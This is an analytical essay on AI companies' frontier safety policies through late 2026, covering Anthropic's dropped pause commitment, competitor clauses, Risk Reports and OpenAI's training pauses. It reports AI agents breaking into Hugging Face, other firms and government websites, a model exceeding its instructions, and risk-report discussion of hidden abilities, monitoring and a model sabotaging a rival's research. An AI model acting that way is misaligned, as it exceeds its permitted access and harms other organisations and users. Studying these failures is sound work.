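Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises of more disclosure. It has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In each report it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry, and say whether the benefits justify the risks. It has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

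Anthropic must publish extra disclosures if it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead "based partly on a marginal risk analysis", which uses the risk that other companies' models pose anyway as its baseline. The disclosures must cover what Anthropic knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

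Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund say this approval is necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but under the policy's wording, a partial role requires only the extra disclosure.

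Anthropic does not define "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. An officer who thought marginal risk was one consideration among several could therefore keep the decision with the executives. Also, the board and the Trust approve the report, not the release. Anthropic doesn't publish a report with each new model, and it is unclear whether a launch between two reports must wait for their approval.

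Outside review is rarer still, because Anthropic must commission it only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days after receiving it to publish their comments, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them before going ahead.

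The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic (2026) called these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" when it announced version 3.0, and said it would grade its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

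By 2 April Anthropic had met two of its goals, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had launched its "moonshot" research projects on security and completed an internal report on data retention. The company could finish both in a few weeks, so they are weak evidence of how it will treat a goal that conflicts with a product launch. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to meet them.

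### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says it dropped the commitment mainly because of a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little unless others show it too. It argues that if a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

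This is the usual argument for flexibility, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the commitment when it did. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the footnote in version 2.2 would already have let the company lower its safeguards if it did arise.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for not wanting to wait. He thought that running both plans at once would confuse everyone, because the Roadmap sets ambitious but achievable goals for staff, while the old policy required whatever would make the risk low. He also expected that a company using its exception at the last moment would alarm nobody and would teach its rivals that they could scrap commitments when they became inconvenient.

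Karnofsky also objected that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting how capable its models were. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the matching requirements in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's products heavily enough to have a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have badly damaged Anthropic. He did not believe the company had made any unreasonable judgements, but he said he had felt the pressure.

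Events just before the rewrite fit this account. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for about a year, so the decision on Opus 4.6 probably did not cause the change. But it shows that Anthropic was close to a threshold that would have placed further requirements on it.

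The incentive problem is real, but Anthropic could have dealt with it without removing the consequences. It could have asked an outside body, which would lose nothing by saying that a model had crossed a threshold, to make that decision. Version 3.0 also keeps some of the old incentive. Anthropic still has a reason to avoid declaring a model "highly capable", because doing so could oblige it to delay and to submit to outside review.

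Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments and competitors, but it found that its thresholds did not persuade others. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

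Karnofsky thought that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and its rivals would gain. That is a good reason to doubt that a pause would prompt governments to act, but a weaker reason to drop the pause commitment, which was also meant to keep a possibly dangerous model from the public. Anthropic had shown it could act on an unproven risk when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although those safeguards were a much smaller burden than a long pause would have been.

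Finally, Anthropic argues that some future safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left its own higher levels mostly blank, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet, but it declined because this would have defeated their purpose.

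### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics say that Anthropic's staff had described the policy to them as binding. One recalls employees telling him this more than a dozen times, often to reassure him that the company had made at least one firm commitment about when it would stop. Another argues that people chose jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The critics are recalling private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

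The public wording supports both sides. A "public commitment not to train or deploy" sounds binding, but the footnote made it conditional from October 2024, and Anthropic had always been free to amend the policy. Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause by one company as a central aim, and that early proposals for such policies included exceptions for cases where rivals were careless. He also accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it.

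The footnote is only a partial defence. It applied only if a careless rival posed a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic did not claim in February that such a rival existed. Anthropic instead used its power to amend the policy, which is much broader than the footnote because it does not depend on what any rival has done. Someone who had read all of version 2.2 would have known that a careless rival could weaken the promise, but would have had less reason to expect Anthropic to withdraw it before such a rival appeared.

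The complaint is therefore that Anthropic withdrew its promise, not that it broke the promise by releasing a model. Withdrawing a commitment openly, before it becomes hard to keep, is more honest than breaking it under pressure. But withdrawal still harms the people who relied on the commitment, and it gives everyone a reason to trust its replacements less.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it made clear that it remained free to pause when the appendix did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is accurate because a company can always be more careful than its own policy requires, but it does not restore the pause commitment.

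The changes to the definition of "highly capable" have more practical effect, because the duties to delay depend on that definition. The February wording could have meant that AI doubles either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research effort may not bring twice as much progress. In a worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

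Under version 3.4, of 8 July, AI progress must now run at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, AI tools that only brought it back to normal would not cross the threshold, even though they had doubled the pace. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A model can also qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

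Anthropic gives a coherent reason for each of these choices. Together, the choices mean that AI could greatly speed up research before either duty to delay applies.

Version 3.3, of 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. This seems to be a higher bar than the "significant" help in the February wording. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, whereas the earlier wording referred to damage far beyond that. Anthropic suggests judging the model's effect against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's new release would not make Anthropic's model look less dangerous.

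Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report, not just under the narrow conditions in the February text. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. But version 3.4 weakened oversight by employees. Anthropic previously had to share complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change matters because employees who see the complete report are one of the few checks on what Anthropic leaves out of the public version.

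### What became weaker, stronger or more open

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They worried most that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model despite a promise to pause would have drawn heavy public criticism and perhaps government intervention. They doubt that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would provoke the same reaction.

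They became more positive as they studied the policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They reasoned that if Anthropic would not have paused, it had two options. It could keep the promise and then use the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in exchange. They preferred the second option, and they valued the Risk Reports especially because these also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

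Their conclusion depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused, which nobody can now test. The temptation they describe remains, because Anthropic can still justify a release with a marginal-risk argument. But version 3.0 is stricter than the 2024 footnote in two respects. When Anthropic uses this argument, it must show more of its reasoning, including a published comparison with competitors, and if the argument plays a major role, it needs approval from people outside the executive team.

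The new policy also requires less of Anthropic in advocating for regulation. Under the footnote, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. It now has to report what steps it took, which it could do truthfully even if it had taken very few. Williams and Freund think that a company that blames a collective action problem for its decision should push harder for rules that bind everyone. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept easily whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability.

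When a careless rival has a model of similar strength, version 3.0 mostly makes explicit what the footnote already allowed. The commitment was weakened mainly in the cases the footnote did not cover. Anthropic previously had to have strong safeguards when it knew little about its rivals, or when its model was dangerous in biology but could not yet transform AI research. In those cases, it now has to provide only the protections in its own plan, and it can choose whether to delay any further.

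## Has any company released a model because a rival already had?

Four releases up to early December 2026 come closest to the situation competitor clauses describe: OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Neither company justified any of these releases by saying that a rival's weaker safeguards allowed it to lower its own. OpenAI did compare gpt-oss with rivals' products, however, and the comparison contributed to its decision to release the model. Many other models were released in the same period, and some companies may have lowered their safeguards without saying so.

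### What would count as using a clause

A company uses a competitor clause if it releases a model with less protection than its rules called for because of what another developer had released or how poorly that developer had protected it. Hurrying a launch because a rival has announced something is ordinary competition if the safeguards stay the same. One test is whether the company's rules would still have allowed the release if the rival's model had not existed.

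OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to disclose a decision to lower their safeguards because of a rival, but Google DeepMind and Meta have not. Silence is therefore much better evidence about some companies than about others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has made such a decision. Hearing nothing reduces that chance to about 5% if the company would announce the decision four times out of five, but leaves it at 20% if the company would never announce it. OpenAI's formal exception is closer to the first case, because using it without an announcement would break the company's own rules. Meta's definition of a critical model and OpenAI's ordinary review of safeguards are closer to the second.

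The leading companies may also have had few opportunities to use these clauses, because their newest models seldom have an equal at release. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues still described lowering safeguards to match a competitor as something companies "may decide" to do, not something any had done.

### gpt-oss and its open-weight rivals

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so before the release the company tested what an attacker could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the work. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on tasks related to creating a threat, and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as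 a coding agent on practice hacking problems.

The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. It did slightly better in biology than other companies' open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of them nearly matched it. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. They said their results had contributed to the decision to release it.

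OpenAI therefore had two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first was that the model stayed below the High threshold even after hostile training, so the framework did not require the safeguards that High models need. The second was that open-weight models nearly as capable were already available. Only the second argument depends on rivals, and OpenAI's rules would have allowed the release without it.

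The comparison would have mattered far more if the altered model had reached High. OpenAI could hardly have argued that removable safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, so it would have had to keep the weights private or rely on its competitor clause. The gpt-oss decision shows that OpenAI will consider rivals' models when deciding whether to release its own, but not that it will release a dangerous model because a rival has done so.

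### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Dario Amodei's account, discussed in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use these models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public once it had stronger cyber safeguards.

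The stated reason was the risk the models posed to other people's systems. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", with the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. By his account, no competitor had an equal model in the spring, so Anthropic could not have claimed that attackers would use a rival's model instead.

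Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required the wait. None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 concerns customers who use a model for cyberattacks, and the policy requires delay only for models that greatly speed up AI research. The Mythos decision is therefore evidence of how Anthropic's leaders behave when they are ahead and worried, but it is little evidence of whether the policy would restrain them if they wanted to go faster.

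Amodei said of the delay in October: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei listed the delay among nine sacrifices in the company's defence, so he had an obvious reason to stress how much it had lost. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that the decisions were real sacrifices but thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He does not say whether Mythos was one of these. Any company might, for instance, release a new model to a few partners first if it was expensive to run.

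The same month, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model and four months after it released one to the public. If Anthropic had released its first one in February without the new safeguards, attackers could have used those abilities for most of a year before GLM-5.3 came close.

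GLM-5.3 also gave Anthropic its first good reason to argue that strict cyber safeguards on its older Mythos-class models no longer achieved much. Anthropic instead became more cautious with its newer ones. By the end of November, it was withholding some of them from general release until its misuse classifiers improved, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. Those models may well be stronger than GLM-5.3, in which case the argument would not have applied to them.

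Anthropic's biological safeguards are a better example of a company keeping its protections while others had weaker ones. Amodei said that these safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If customers can get fewer refusals from a rival, the safeguards lose Anthropic business. Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, so lowering them would break one of the few unconditional commitments it has left.

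### Marginal risk in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic must assess both absolute risk and marginal risk, the risk its models add given what other developers are doing, in its Risk Reports. A figure for marginal risk therefore does not by itself mean that the company relied on it. Anthropic gave its view of both in August 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It would have relied on marginal risk if it had found the absolute risk too high and gone ahead because rivals posed the same risk anyway.

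Anthropic did not make this argument about misaligned models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases the case on misalignment on eight claims, all of which concern Anthropic's own models and protections or the soundness of its analysis. For example, it argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the damage from the misalignment it knows about. Another Anthropic risk report does discuss competitors, but as possible victims. One of the eight dangers it considers is that a Claude model sabotages research at another large AI developer.

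A comparison with rivals would be a weak argument here in any case, especially for Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic keeps for internal use and describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The comparison is more tempting for chemical and biological weapons, but it is unclear from the eight claims how much weight Anthropic gave it there.

METR's external *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, but not all of its reasoning. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review, but METR kept the right to disclose whether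 its findings depended on anything removed.

Anthropic does not need to cite rivals' releases as long as it can argue that the absolute risk from its own models is low. The disagreement over the threshold suggests that this may become harder to argue. A company that can no longer show that its models are safe in absolute terms has to delay release, add protections or justify the release by comparison with rivals. If that comparison played a major role in Anthropic's decision, the company would need approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

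### Which rule allowed GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with restrictions on its cyber functions, after designating it Critical in cybersecurity. The order of events suggests that OpenAI did not rely on the competitor exception in its framework, though someone who remembered Fortune's April 2025 headline about "critical risk" models might conclude that it did.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine reported. On 18 August it said internal tests showed Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and that work would remain paused until staff had moved the model to better protected systems. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards it required for such capabilities in *Path to Astra*. It then released the model with stronger protections against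 harmful cyber use.

Those steps follow OpenAI's ordinary rule for releasing a Critical model. The company was adding safeguards, whereas the competitor clause exists to reduce them.

The clause would also have been difficult to invoke, because OpenAI would have needed a rival with weak safeguards. The nearest rival was Anthropic, which had spent four months building extra cyber safeguards before it released Fable 5. GLM-5.3's near match with Mythos became public only in October. OpenAI could perhaps have cited a weaker open-weight model that met its High threshold, but Astra was far more capable, so OpenAI would have struggled to meet the condition about overall risk.

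Competition may still have affected the launch. Anthropic's Mythos-class models had been on general sale for about three months, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to compete with them. The Safety Advisory Group could also have considered those models in its ordinary review of Astra's safeguards.

The Astra release does expose a different weakness. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before it had a model with Critical cyber capabilities, but it set out its requirements for such models only once it had one. The August pause limited the problem, because OpenAI stopped work on Astra while it built the protections. But a company that writes a safety standard for a finished product knows what the standard will require of it, and has a reason to write one that the product can meet.

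### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also stopped or delayed work several times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| July | Some frontier model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Its agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra | It could not rule out that the model would reach Critical |
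| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold | It was still securing its research systems after the break-in |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached a public chatbot during training; others entered government websites without permission |
| 28 September | The rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns |

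These pauses were only partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and work on customer products continued during the August pause. OpenAI said it used the time to attack and strengthen its research systems and to extend its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping.

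In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts consulted by Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, which is small for OpenAI, so the main burden was probably lost time. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure and were arguing for common standards that would spare careful companies such a disadvantage.

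OpenAI had other strong reasons to stop. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any company whose software breaks into other firms faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, whatever its views on catastrophic risk. InfoCom reports that the September pause also followed security failures, including one in which an agent's use of the chatbot leaked users' images.

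OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra can also be explained by either safety or commercial concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a poor product, since a business can't safely give it access to its files and accounts. OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. Still, it had planned to release the model and gave up whatever revenue and attention the launch would have brought.

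OpenAI's competitors had suffered similar failures, so it could also have pointed to them and carried on. By late September, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, Google had reported the same number for Gemini, and Meta had reported one for its Muse model. Altman instead wrote that month that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He added that pacing did not mean stopping. His statement is in some tension with a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards because of a competitor, although OpenAI could reply that an adjustment meeting all five conditions would not be reckless.

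Anthropic at first argued that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's in August because its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might call for one, Axios reported. It had disclosed three break-ins of its own less than three weeks earlier. Anthropic then made temporary changes to its pace too, according to Fortune (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called these changes a good first step but objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

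### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

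The company linked the delay to safety and security work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had moved dozens of technical employees to that work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei said a six-week delay was "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would lose less than that if its other research continued at full speed, because it postponed only the start of one training run.

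Amodei also believes that Anthropic recovers some of what it loses by delaying a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, visible caution helps Anthropic hire and pushes its rivals to follow. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he gives no figures.

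Security work also has commercial value. Controls that stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights also stop a competitor, and Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure systems to protect its algorithmic secrets. A company might accept a six-week delay for that reason even if it thought the danger to the public was small.

Tech Trenches questions how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

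The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before it publicly presented the delay as an example of responsible pacing. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but some funds had to buy them regardless because a stock index added the company at that day's close.

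## Have companies' safety commitments weakened over time?

Safety commitments can weaken in three ways. A company can rewrite a promise so that it requires less, break a promise that is still in force, or protect its models less well than it used to. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, deleting a promise may improve a company's compliance record, because the company can no longer break that promise. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it kept its existing safeguards running.

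Companies have clearly weakened some written promises since 2025, especially promises to pause, and have strengthened others. The evidence of broken promises is a few disputes, several of them over unclear wording. There is little sign that companies have removed safeguards from models in use, although outsiders can see few of those safeguards.

### What else did OpenAI change in April 2025?

OpenAI added a competitor clause, changed its release rule, and stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risk areas in its 2023 framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people. It would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and monitor for misuse after release.

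OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, the company does not explain why the areas it leaves out fail these criteria. Propaganda may fail the last one because it usually works slowly and other people can answer it, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released.

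Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. It told Axios that it had built new tests for this, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI's May 2026 document on how it meets its legal obligations also includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore still assesses the danger, but outside the framework that contains its strictest promises.

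OpenAI also narrowed its testing of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. In 2023 it planned to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In the 2025 text, it mentions fine-tuning as a step to take if it will release the model's weights. This makes some sense, because someone who can only send requests to a model is much less able to retrain it. But a thief who stole the weights could retrain them freely, so a test without fine-tuning may understate the capabilities that thief would get.

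One less noticed loss is OpenAI's commitment to look for new categories of risk. In 2023 it promised a "dedicated workstream" for this and admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the 2025 version of its safety framework. None of the twelve companies they studied scored above 10% for promising to look for unknown risks.

Under the new version of its framework, OpenAI also writes Safeguards Reports, which The Decoder reported it planned to publish with each new model. The company promised to look at fewer dangers than before, but to document its protections against the remaining ones more fully.

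### What did xAI and Google DeepMind take out?

Stelling and colleagues also compared two revisions line by line, because xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the study was under way.

xAI's first version was only a draft. In February 2025, xAI (2025) listed tests with placeholder limits, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology where the average expert scores 22.1%, and said it would set the real limits later. In the full version of 20 August, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It had also dropped a commitment to let outside experts attack its safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" had become "may notify".

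xAI also deleted the draft's limits on dangerous capabilities, just after Grok 4, which it released in July, had exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. It had labelled the limits as provisional, so deleting them broke no promise, but it gave no clear reason for doing so.

Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer in September 2025. One threshold for AI research had referred to progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework had named three internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions, and now refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The company had said it would update its safety cases after further attacks on its safeguards and changes in its threat models, and now says it may do so if it thinks this is necessary.

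Google DeepMind (2025) described the change differently, saying it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Both descriptions could be true, because a definition can become better targeted while losing its numbers. But an outsider could at least try to check whether progress had doubled, while "substantially" is too vague to check in the same way. Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered a score, so their comparison does not show whether the whole revision, which also added manipulation, weakened the framework.

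### Revisions since February 2026

Google DeepMind strengthened several provisions in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. It added Tracked Capability Levels, which require proportionate safeguards when a model could cause significant but not severe harm. It also raised the recommended security level for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The newly recommended level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

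A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update a meaningful improvement. But the researcher objects that Google DeepMind does not say who can block a release, when it will involve outsiders, or how it distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm.

When Google DeepMind judges whether a model's protections against misuse are good enough for release, it may also consider whether a similarly capable public model has few protections, because its own release would then probably add little risk. Stelling and colleagues trace this use of marginal risk to the September 2025 version (3.0) of the company's framework. On security, Google DeepMind may accept less than it recommends if its protection matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to be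 stricter than its rival.

Google DeepMind does not list rivals' protections among the factors it considers when deciding whether to release a model that could speed up or automate AI research. This omission makes sense because the argument for matching rivals is weak when the danger is loss of control.

Meta strengthened its commitments the most. Under its February 2025 definition, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model can therefore no longer escape the threshold just because another company has an interchangeable one. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers the framework covers, and promised a preparedness report for each frontier model release, open or closed.

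Meta still takes rivals' models into account by choosing a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other developers', which it uses to anticipate risks and decide which safeguards might apply. It could still hold a model to a lower standard if similar ones are on the market, but it would now have to publish test results for the comparison models.

xAI's wording has become firmer in at least one place. In the 30 June version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI says it "will" assess and reduce the risks from its frontier models at least once a year, though it only "may" run smaller evaluations in between. Microsoft published a new version of its framework in February 2026. It described the framework as flexible and expected to revise it significantly, so the commitments could become stronger or weaker. OpenAI has not yet replaced its April 2025 framework.

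Companies have weakened their promises to pause more consistently than their other safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* claimed that no major lab still had a binding public commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell behind. That claim is too strong unless "binding" means that someone outside the company can enforce the commitment. OpenAI's framework still requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, although OpenAI decides what is sufficient and can change the rule.

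### Have companies kept the promises they still make?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety tests that had once taken months. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for testing, so the shorter tests did not violate it. Whether they were worse depends on the type of test. A computer can run a fixed set of questions in hours with no loss of quality, but a person looking for unexpected behaviour finds less in a week than in three months.

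The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety test report that usually accompanies its models. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. In the framework it published that week, OpenAI promises test results for "major deployments", but the company can decide which releases count as major.

The Midas Project, a campaign group that publicly records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations, has documented three later disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case and the companies' replies.

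In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have required safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that its framework was "ambiguous" and that the requirement was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the framework and disagreed that it was ambiguous.

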